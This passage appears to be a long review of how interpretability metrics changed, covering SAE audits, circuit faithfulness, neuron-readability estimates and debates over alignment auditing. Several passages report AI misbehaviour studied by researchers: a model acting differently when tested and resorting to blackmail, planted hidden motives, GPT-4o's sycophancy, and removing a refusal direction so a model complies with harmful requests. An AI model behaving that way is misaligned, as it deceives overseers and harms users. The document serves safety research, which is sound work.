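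On nine of the metrics, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training. If the best of the four versions were random each round, this would happen 37.5% of the time (3/4 × 2/4). Someone who trained each version once and published the winner would mostly be reporting the effect of the random start.

The audit found that reconstruction error separates SAEs far more clearly and consistently than any of the metrics that replaced it. But researchers had demoted it because it didn't show whether the features were useful or understandable, and measuring it precisely doesn't change that. They gave up reliability in the hope that the new metrics would be more valid.

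### How far the rankings agree

Chanin also compared how different metrics ranked the SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. On the similar SAEs, even two settings of the same evaluation conflicted, with a correlation of −0.4 between ordinary sparse probing with one feature and with ten.

The fall from 0.44 to 0.08 is less damning than it looks, because similar SAEs offer little real difference to rank. Suppose that two metrics measure exactly the same quality, each with its own random noise. If the quality has variance V among the SAEs and the noise has variance 1, the correlation between the metrics is

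V / (V + 1)

This gives 0.44 when V is 0.79 and 0.08 when V is 0.09. So a ninefold fall in V would explain the whole drop, even if every metric had the same target.

Noise is a weaker explanation here than usual, though, because Chanin had already left out metrics whose signal was smaller than their noise. And 0.44 is low for SAEs that Chanin chose to be as different as possible. Both figures are rough, since each comparison covers four designs. The most likely explanation is that the metrics measure something in common but "SAE quality" has several parts. That would fit Karvonen and colleagues' decision not to combine the SAEBench scores into one.

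The metrics agree too weakly for scores on one to be converted into scores on another. If we treat Chanin's rank correlations as ordinary ones, the formula for converted depression scores, √(2 − 2r), gives a typical error of about 1.06 standard deviations for the very different SAEs and 1.36 for the similar ones. Giving every SAE the average score would produce a smaller error, 1 standard deviation. A researcher who wants to compare an SAE from 2024 with one from 2026 therefore has to score both again on the same metric.

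### An artificial network with known features

Agreement among metrics still doesn't show that any of them is right. For the third check, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial substitute for a language model whose 16,384 features are known in advance. Each feature is a random direction. To produce an activation x, a program decides which features are on, gives each a strength and adds them up:

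x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (usually zero) and b is a constant. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child feature can be on only if its parent is, as "pig" implies "mammal". The SAE receives only x. Chanin can then check how closely the SAE's features match the true directions and whether they switch on for the right inputs.

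Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations and compared them with damaged SAEs, some with random weights, and a perfect one that contained the right answers. The spurious correlation removal score correlated negatively with true quality when the test deleted many features. The score had already fallen during training on a real model, so two quite different checks pointed to the same fault.

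Tests on the artificial network give stronger evidence that a metric is bad than that it is good. The network was built to fit the theory behind SAEs, which holds that activations are sums of many features, only a few of which are active at once. If a metric fails where the theory is true by construction, there is little reason to trust it where the theory is in doubt. But passing shows only that the metric tracks the recovery of such features when they exist. Cammarata claims that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and part of that claim is that real language models don't need to be untangled in this way.

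Two of the evaluations could not be included, because automated interpretability needs real text to describe and RAVEL needs a real language model with factual knowledge. Chanin also had to guess what a human concept would correspond to in a network whose features have no meaning. Some test concepts are single features and others are combinations, just as a model might represent "the letter L" as "capital L or lower-case l".

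The steadiest evaluation in the audit adapts work by Kantamneni and colleagues. It uses 113 datasets, compared with 5 in the original sparse probing evaluation, and chooses its classifiers' settings more carefully. Chanin recommends similar changes for the rest of the suite. The audit leaves out the feature absorption score, the newer metric that best explains an old one's errors. This score identifies a particular error that a good sparsity score can hide, and researchers know why the error arises. Chanin omitted it because it diagnoses one fault and was never meant to measure overall quality, which may be why it is easier to believe.

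### Switching off the rest of the network

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that performs a particular task. To test whether a proposed circuit is faithful, researchers ablate the rest of the network by replacing its activations with uninformative ones, then check whether the circuit can still perform the task.

The best-known example comes from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual score compares the circuit's preference for the right name with the full model's:

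faithfulness = 100 × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong)

F is the raw score that the ablated model gives each name, and M is the raw score that the full model gives it. If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points higher than the other name and the circuit alone scores it 3 points higher, the circuit is 75% faithful.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that this percentage depends heavily on how the experimenter performs the ablation. They identify six choices, such as whether to replace whole components or single connections, and whether to fill in zeros, noise, an average activation or an activation from another prompt. The options they list allow 384 combinations in theory, not counting the choice of scoring formula. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination. In the John and Mary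 study, the researchers described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole components.

The choice of filling matters because it changes what the circuit has to do. All the prompts in the GPT-2 experiment call for a name. An average activation over many such prompts can still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between John and Mary. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit has to supply it as well. A researcher could get 75% with one method and 40% with the other, and both results would be correct because the methods test different things. Miller and colleagues therefore don't recommend a single best method, but ask researchers to be clearer about the claim each test supports.

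"Faithful" had no meaning until researchers made six decisions, and those decisions differed from study to study. Later work has shown that some of the choices are worse than others, so the differences are weaker evidence for an undefined target than they first appear.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were. Using an automatic method, they extracted 75 circuits from five small models, with three per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. By the usual standard of structural overlap, the models seemed to have separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

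But the circuits were largely interchangeable. Connections found with one band of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits. The team's explanation is that a network has several routes for the same information, and because the extraction method discards connections one at a time, tiny differences in the input determine which route survives.

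The team also found a fault in the common way of scoring circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. If a component has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes 2 of them, the test keeps all 100, so the score also reflects the 98 that the extraction method removed. Keeping only the selected connections lowered the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and showed that the circuits were interchangeable, which the looser test had hidden.

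This replacement comes closer than any other in interpretability to what Joule and Thomson did for the air thermometer. The stricter score shows that the old one was too high, by how much, and why. The team also checked that its tests could detect a real difference. It trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation in six of them that the two rules used different components. The team's method could tell the rules apart.

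The result is limited to five models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and mainly to a simple copying task. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement covered only part of the analysis. The circuits consist of connections between whole components, so the study could have missed specialisation inside a component. It could also have missed an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points.

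The study changes the target as well as the metric. Researchers used to speak of "the" circuit for a task, but if many circuits do equally well, there is no single one to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit by what it does, as a sparse set of parts that recovers much of the model's performance, and they accept that which circuit they find depends on the method. The computation stayed the same across their circuits, which suggests a real target, though a different one from the diagram of connections that earlier studies tried to draw.

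### From 1.7% to 90% of neurons

The interpretability score that has changed most is the oldest one, the share of neurons whose role people can recognise. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That same year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a small language model in which one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

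In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

| Year | Network | Who or what judged | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 | GPT-4, from short descriptions it wrote | Neurons whose description captures over half the variance in their activity | About 1.7% |
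| 2023 | A one-layer language model | A rater with a rubric | Points out of 14 | Median of 0 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Newer tools, in preliminary audits | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

The network, the tool and the counting rule all changed between the first row and the last. Each could account for some of the rise.

Networks may have become easier to interpret. Cammarata's evidence comes mainly from the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary design improvements, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its once unreadable last layer easy to interpret. Designers had introduced such improvements to help deep layers learn, and interpretability was a side effect. If something similar happened to language models, the low scores of 2023 may have been accurate for the networks of the time.

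Tools have improved too. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool used to study the neuron had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

The counting rule probably matters a great deal. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the figures behind the first estimate. GPT-4 wrote short descriptions that captured more than half the variance for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. Capturing half the variance is a demanding standard because weak activations count as well as strong ones. For example, in every 1,000 tokens, the Titanic neuron might fire at strength 10 on 10 tokens about the Titanic, at strength 3 on 200 tokens about other voyages, and not at all on the rest. The description "fires on the Titanic" would identify the neuron's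 strongest response perfectly but capture only about 38% of the variance. The neuron would therefore fail the 2023 rule, though it could easily count as having one main job with a related offshoot under the 2026 rule.

The unit also changed. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job each in 81% of neurons. But those two jobs may differ, and someone counting whole neurons would call such a neuron mixed. The choice of unit would matter little for GPT-2, whose neurons never take large negative values, but it could matter a lot for Qwen3-32B.

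Cammarata warns that the number depends on how far one looks into weak activations, on the depth of the layer and on what one regards as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as the same. Among strong activations in the samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small. Cammarata thinks a single score is not very important, and kept it only because early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number". It should broadly indicate what kind of network one is dealing with, and researchers should not optimise for it.

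These are sensible cautions, and they make the 90% estimate a weak basis for any claim of progress since 2023. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in people believing that networks are readable, because it specialises in reading them. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On the other hand, Cammarata helped to establish the pessimistic view and is now contradicting it in public. We can't judge from either fact whether the estimate is right, so tests by other people are more valuable.

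### Tests and objections in November 2026

Goodfire's follow-up to the estimate, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a different unit, the "mode". The team traced what drives a neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, then grouped these uses into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. The team acknowledges that some neurons have several meanings.

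Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of neurons predict the neurons' behaviour. Given only a description, a language model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description of a neuron for Colorado would be enough to pick out passages about Colorado. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and replace its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Both tests favour strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues defend on the grounds that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly.

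Support from outside the company came before the essay. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAEs do, and introduced a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

In late November two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, proposed another way of counting. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Someone who looked only at the inputs would call them unrelated, and the automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

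This is a good explanation of an old metric's error, because it shows how a neuron with one function could fail a test based on inputs, but it does not confirm the 90%. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts *at once* in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds "John" in one sentence and "Tuesday" in another would pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time, though it would have two functions by Cammarata's count.

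Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than trained probes. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. These results show that neurons are useful without any extra training, whatever the right percentage is.

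Critics have questioned both the measurements and their importance. The neuron paper had reported that removing the weakest 92.2% of the tested activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models therefore seem easier to understand if cleanness is measured by the share, but harder if someone has to read all the active neurons.

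The scope of the original test also affected the result. Goodfire's model sends each token to a few specialised "experts" and to one shared expert, which the paper's test left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, it found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that the paper's figure implies. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the required share to 12%.

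In a second LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results hold beyond the prompts Goodfire tested. Part of the original purpose of this research was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A high score on ordinary text does not show whether a method can do this, and the information that SAEs lost had mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

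More senior researchers were also unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

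Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true because they measure different things. Someone could know the job of nearly every part in a car factory and still be unable to say how the factory makes a car, or what would happen if a supplier sent the wrong steel. Cammarata concedes that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If researchers call both percentages "understanding", they will find it hard to say whether the field has made progress.

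### Rescoring the networks of 2023

A fairly simple experiment could separate the three changes by starting with GPT-2's score of 1.7% and changing one thing at a time. Researchers would first replace GPT-4's descriptions with ones from a current research agent, still requiring each description to capture half the variance. Any rise in the score would be due to the better tool. They would then apply the 2026 rule, one main job for each pole, to the same descriptions of the same neurons. Any further rise would be due to the rule, and any remaining gap between GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B would be due to the networks.

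Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-2's score rose from 1.7% to 10% with the new tool and then to 80% with the new rule. Most of its neurons would then have been readable in 2023 by today's standard, and most of the apparent progress would be a change in what counts as readable. If the score instead reached only 15% after both steps, the old pessimism about those networks would have been roughly right. The order of the steps could affect how much each one adds, because a better description may help more under one rule than under the other, so it would be worth scoring Qwen3-32B by the 2023 rule too. The one-layer model needs the same comparison, with the original 14-point rubric applied to neurons from both periods.

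The experiment would also need a control, and the obvious one is a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Méloux and colleagues found that several methods give plausible explanations of random networks, and they argue that researchers should test explanations against explicit alternative hypotheses and state how uncertain the explanations are. If the new procedure found one main job in 60% of the random network's poles, a score of 80% for the real network would be much less impressive.

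The evidence from the image model is partial and mixed. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, the deep layers were still messy, so the improved design seems to have made a difference. But the famous neuron that responded to cats and cars counted as mixed in the old tally and counts as having a single function in the new one, even though the network didn't change. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. The new classification corrects a mistake if the V shape predicts how the neuron responds to pictures without cats or cars, and otherwise it relaxes the standard.

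No one has yet made this comparison for language models. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim. Including GPT-2 would show how much of the rise since 2023 is real.

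## How strong is the case for ordinary refinement?

The case is good for particular instruments, where researchers have found and fixed definite faults. It is weaker for interpretability and alignment as whole fields. One defence is that interpretability already has the shared concepts and standards of an established science, so changing metrics is part of its normal work. Another is that metrics can change as long as researchers use a fixed goal to decide which ones to keep.

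### Kuhn's terms

The first defence uses terms from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, which Sharkey (2025) summarises in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. A paradigm is the concepts, theories and methods that researchers in a field share, along with their standards for what counts as a contribution. A new field has no paradigm, and its researchers do not yet agree on any theory or body of facts. Once they settle on a paradigm, they do normal science, which means using it to solve puzzles. Results that don't fit the paradigm are anomalies. Normal science resolves many of them, but if enough remain, the field enters a crisis in which researchers question its basic assumptions and try new theories. The crisis ends when most researchers have adopted a paradigm that handles the anomalies better.

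A change of metric means something different at each stage. In normal science, researchers usually keep the same target and improve the instrument, as Regnault did when he compared thermometers. In a crisis, they may replace the target along with the metric, because the paradigm sets the standards for what counts as a contribution. In a field without a paradigm, metrics may differ because each group has its own. So the refinement reading holds only if interpretability has a paradigm and most changes of metric happened within it.

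### Sharkey's two waves

Lee Sharkey, who works on interpretability at Goodfire, calls the post's claims about mechanistic interpretability vague and partly subjective. This field explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts. Sharkey argues that it never lacked a paradigm because it inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks.

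Interpretability inherited from neuroscience the idea that networks represent things, and that one representation can be spread over many neurons. It also inherited methods. Researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and switching off part of a network resembles cooling or burning part of a brain. The two fields also have similar standards for what counts as a finding. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported one that responded to Donald Trump in 2021.

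Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees smaller "waves", each with its own methods and standards. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many machine learning researchers doubted that networks contained readable structure, so documenting some was a contribution. That wave ended in a crisis over an anomaly, neurons with several unrelated roles. Neuroscientists had known of such cells since perhaps 1998, so Sharkey blames the crisis on a failure to borrow enough from neuroscience. The crisis began to ease in 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* studied a possible cause of these neurons in depth. Researchers then took up sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that neuroscientists had used since the 1990s and that includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

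The second wave has had both solved and unsolved anomalies. Researchers largely understood one called shrinkage. The penalty on feature strength in SAE training makes each feature weaker than it should be. Suppose a single feature of true strength c is active, its direction has length 1, and the SAE gives it strength h. Training minimises

(c − h)² + λh

and the minimum is at h = c − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.9 and a feature of strength 0.2 comes out at 0.1. Researchers responded with designs that decide whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is. This is refinement in the plainest sense, since the cause, direction and size of the error all follow from the training formula.

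Other anomalies have not been fixed. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists several, including feature absorption and the lack of an agreed account of representations that span several layers. Small SAEs miss features, and the features of larger ones are not basic units. Results on practical tasks are mixed, and Sharkey regards the Google DeepMind team's disappointing probes for harmful intent as the final setback that started a crisis in 2025.

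Most seriously, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey now believes that many of the field's conceptual problems follow from this. Sparsity scores count features, so without a definition researchers can't say what the right count would be. The best-known argument that interpretability has a paradigm therefore also contains evidence for the view that the target is undefined.

Sharkey's tentative remedy is parameter decomposition, which splits up the network's parameters (the numbers set by training) instead of its activations. The components must add up to the original network, so the method should leave nothing out. Each component should also be simple, and any one input should need only a few of them. Sharkey calls these components mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one. A commenter pointed out that one component might still be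 a large remainder that nobody can explain, in which case a perfect sum would be little evidence that anyone understood the network. Sharkey stressed that the benefits were theoretical and that the method did not yet amount to a third wave.

Eighteen months later, the main groups have gone in different directions. DeepMind's team judges its work by practical tasks, Anthropic's translates activations into text, and Cammarata, also at Goodfire, has returned to neurons. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the evidence about neurons, the anomaly that ended the first wave was partly a measurement error. All this fits Kuhn's scheme, since rival proposals are normal in a crisis. But quick agreement on parameter decomposition would also have fit, so the fit is weak evidence that interpretability is maturing.

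### No paradigm, or no good one?

Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey on the Alignment Forum, doubted that the proposed remedy was so different from the second wave. Shai rewrote part of the post with "activation" in place of "parameter", and the argument still seemed to work. Shai also asked what difference the label "pre-paradigmatic" made, since people who use it probably mean that the field has no *good* paradigm. Sharkey wasn't sure that the question had practical consequences, and accepted that interpretability might well be pre-paradigmatic if one regards it as a branch of machine learning. Because the classification depends on one's point of view, it gives little support to the case for refinement.

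A commenter with a background in neuroscience questioned whether interpretability inherited its approach from that field. Researchers in nearly every experimental science turn things up, down or off to see what happens, so doing this to networks doesn't make interpretability a branch of neuroscience. Many of the ideas the two fields share also date from a time when neuroscientists and AI researchers worked more closely together.

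A year before Sharkey's post, Tan (2024) took a stricter view in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*. Tan scored each candidate paradigm out of five, asking whether there was good reason to believe it, how widely it applied, and whether other researchers could build on it.

| Candidate paradigm | Reason to believe it | Generality | Basis for further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical description of circuits in transformers, the networks behind language models | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
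| Linear representation: concepts are directions in activation space | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition: networks represent more features than they have dimensions | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The marks are Tan's impressions, from a post Tan described as rough, but the reasons are useful. Tan objects that the top candidate describes models at too low a level. Someone could know all of an organism's chemistry and still not know whether it has goals. The problem with linear representation is that it is hard to refute. If researchers fail to find a direction for a concept, the data may be poor, or the model may not represent the concept linearly.

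Tan also describes a thought experiment, credited to Jake Mendel, in which animals differ only in leg length and tail length, and the data contain just three species. An SAE would probably learn one feature per species. Each feature would be easy to interpret, and one active feature would be enough to describe each animal, but the SAE would not have found the two quantities that generate the data. An interpretability rating would not reveal this failure, but testing the SAE on an unfamiliar combination of leg and tail lengths would.

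Thomas Kwa thinks people misuse the term "pre-paradigmatic" in a way that leads to bad research habits. Some writers on the forum LessWrong conclude from the term that researchers in a young field should spend a lot of effort explaining their frameworks to one another. Kwa reads Kuhn as saying that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with rival approaches already consider important. He therefore thinks researchers should find out what their rivals consider hard and solve it with their own methods.

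Kwa's criterion is more useful than Sharkey's for judging metrics. An SAE that reconstructs activations better than other SAEs will impress only people who already believe in SAEs, but one that beats an ordinary probe at spotting harmful requests would impress others too. SAEs lost that comparison, which led some of their own developers to cut back their work on them.

### A fixed goal for changing proxies

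The DeepMind team's later plan makes this kind of test a rule. Nanda, Engels and colleagues distinguish a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal on the way to safe artificial general intelligence, from a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. Researchers should choose another proxy if success on the current one would not make them believe they had moved closer to the North Star. Replacing proxies is then routine, provided the goal is precise enough for researchers to tell a good proxy from a bad one.

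Some of the team's goals meet that condition. One is to stop models from acting differently when tested, which is precise enough to rule out the tempting proxy of counting how often a model says it is being tested. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, several changes to the model's internal activity stopped it from mentioning tests but did not bring out the blackmail that another change did. A researcher who counted mentions would have scored all of these changes as complete successes. But the goal is narrow, because a model that misbehaves in 20% of cases whether or not it recognises a test would fully meet it. The team acknowledges that this goal is far from the whole problem.

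Another project aimed to control what a model learns when researchers can't remove a misleading clue from its training data. In the proxy task, every training example contained the clue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They tried several methods before finding one that worked, and the goal was clear enough for them to tell failure from success.

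Goals about hidden motives are less exact. The team wants to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, and its proxy is finding a motive that researchers have planted in a current model. It doubts one early audit because the auditors' data included a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The North Star gives a reason to worry about this, since a dangerous future model may leave no such documents, but it doesn't determine how far to discount the result. The team also thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on detecting deception until better natural examples exist. It can use that goal to question the available proxies, but not to derive a sound one.

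Reconstruction error also fits the rule less neatly. The team now sees no clear goal behind the metric, but its main goal used to be ambitious reverse-engineering, which zero error would have helped greatly. The team gave up that goal as well as the metric, so it was not judging a proxy against a fixed goal.

The team also lets researchers refine a North Star during a project, begin with a tentative one, or explore freely and choose a proxy afterwards. A proxy chosen late can still provide a fair test. In one project, researchers noticed that a model trained to reason differed from its base model mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where it went back over its work. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but failed to do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal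 when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They chose the test after having the idea, but it could still have failed. As a safeguard, the team recommends limiting exploration to a set time, ideally two weeks, and dropping a line of work that has produced no proxy task by then.

The plan has drawn two criticisms. *Balancing rigor and utility* supports it but warns of Goodhart's law. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also support it and give the same warning, and they recommend regularly asking how a proxy could diverge from its goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that scoring interventions crowds out the attempt to understand models. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, whose explanations may describe thoughts the model never had and don't show which part of an activation led to them.

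The team answers the second worry by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. This answer works for particular claims, but it helps less with the largest goal, that the arrival of general AI should "go well", because researchers cannot check a proxy against that goal until it is too late to choose another. A commenter who works on such practical methods thought that the methods could prevent a catastrophe, but that they might not let anyone know in advance that the problem was solved.

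### Should alignment auditing have a score?

Sam Marks of Anthropic wanted one part of alignment research to have a score that everybody tries to raise. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (August 2025), Marks wrote of alignment researchers that "we don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working". People who design network architectures can try to predict text better with a given amount of computing power, and people who make systems faster can measure speed. Marks imagines an alignment researcher, by contrast, who can't tell a friend whether fixing one bad habit in a model would count as progress on alignment.

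Marks lists four problems that follow:

- The field is hard to grow, because newcomers don't know what to work on.
- Nobody can tell which lines of research are paying off and deserve more investment.
- Researchers defer to a few leading thinkers, who disagree with one another and may be wrong.
- A team can't easily tell whether its own project is going well before others react to the published paper.

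The proposed metric is how often an automated auditor succeeds on a standard set of test models. Researchers would give the auditor a new tool and see whether its success rate rose. Anthropic had just run such a comparison, in which interpretability tools and a search of the training data seemed to help most. Marks claimed only that the metric had "the right shape". There was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and the team had to use it both to tune and to evaluate the auditor.

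Richard Ngo objected that the title was an oxymoron, because great science produces new concepts that can't be compared quantitatively with the old ones. Marks replied that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem that no one else can, as the physicists of 1945 did with the atomic bomb. Ngo then wrote that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they lead people astray. Ngo regarded the four problems as roughly what one should expect in a productive science, since newcomers to a confusing field ought to be unsure what to do. Ngo added that if physicists had settled on a score after Galileo, they would have missed most of what came later, and that nobody could have specified in advance which problems Darwin's theory would solve.

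Marks strongly agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and denied calling for metrics in general. The post proposed one specific metric, and Marks asked Ngo what was wrong with it. Their exchange ends without a reply from Ngo on auditing itself.

Ngo's general claim is too strong, because Thomson's definition of temperature introduced a new concept and physicists could still convert old thermometer readings to it. Ngo is more persuasive about newcomers, who may learn to raise someone else's score before they learn to question it. But this defence of a field without agreed metrics doesn't support the refinement reading, because it depends on the field still being confused about its subject.

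Other safety researchers, including Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, raised concerns about the proposed metric. Roger expected most auditing methods to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given test model, so raising a success rate from 50% to 60% would matter little. Roger thought the hard part was building good test models. Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test models would differ too much from dangerous future systems. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply questioning them works better now than Greenblatt expects it to later.

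A researcher would need about 400 audits with the tool and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the metric from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. An automated auditor can run that many, and Marks values automation because human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. But 800 audits of one test model give a precise result for that model only. Marks estimated that the first test model had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build, and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3.

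The 2026 audits with natural language autoencoders compared tools, as Marks had hoped, but they used a different auditor and scoring rule from earlier audits, so the success rates don't form a trend. Without a standard test, a better score may reflect a better tool, a more capable auditor or a more lenient scoring rule.

### Failure without a crisis

Christopher Potts of Stanford thinks that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than people in any other part of AI. In 2026 he compared them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Some reports had attributed supposed breakthroughs in post-training to test material leaking into the training data, and found that the methods added little to the original model. Other papers found the opposite. Post-training researchers carried on and made progress without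 announcing a crisis.

This is a fair warning against treating a public change of mind as proof that a field is in trouble, since interpretability researchers may simply publish their doubts more readily. But the comparison isn't exact. Researchers who suspect contamination can retest the model on new questions because they broadly agree on what a correct answer is. Interpretability researchers often have no comparable agreement to rely on. Potts partly accepts this, allowing that the worry may come from a field still working out its true goals, but denies that interpretability is in worse shape than other areas of AI.

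Potts also sees a danger in staying at that stage. In linguistics, where Potts began, Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism in 1995 as a "program" rather than a theory, and more than 30 years later it still hasn't become one. Without benchmarks, Potts argues, famous groups get attention whatever they do, while an outsider with a strange idea has no quick way to show that it works. This supports Marks's complaint about deference to a few leading thinkers. It also answers part of Ngo's objection, since benchmarks can help new ideas as well as hold them back.

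*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives examples of results that would pass Kwa's test. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of explaining an image classifier to find a classifier that set a record on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, which people with no interest in interpretability could recognise as a success. But the examples are about making models better, and Potts had no success story about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the fault to a circuit or a set of activations. If asked to stake a livelihood on whether a model was safe, Potts would rely first on a huge amount of adversarial testing and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

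The record has improved a little since then. Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6's wrong-language answers was useful debugging, but it fell short of catching a dangerous motive.

Potts also offers encouragement by pointing out that number theory and neural networks both looked irrelevant before they became important. This argument has the same weakness as the one from the history of the thermometer, because such lists rarely include fields that sceptics were right to dismiss.

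### Three scientific standards

The most direct evidence against the refinement reading would be that interpretability's methods still fail tests that any mature science should pass. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three such tests. An interpretability claim should be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism turns up in repeated runs and under small changes; and predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to tell in advance where a model will fail. The paper rates four common families of methods.

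| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, which shows the parts of the input a model weighs most heavily | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

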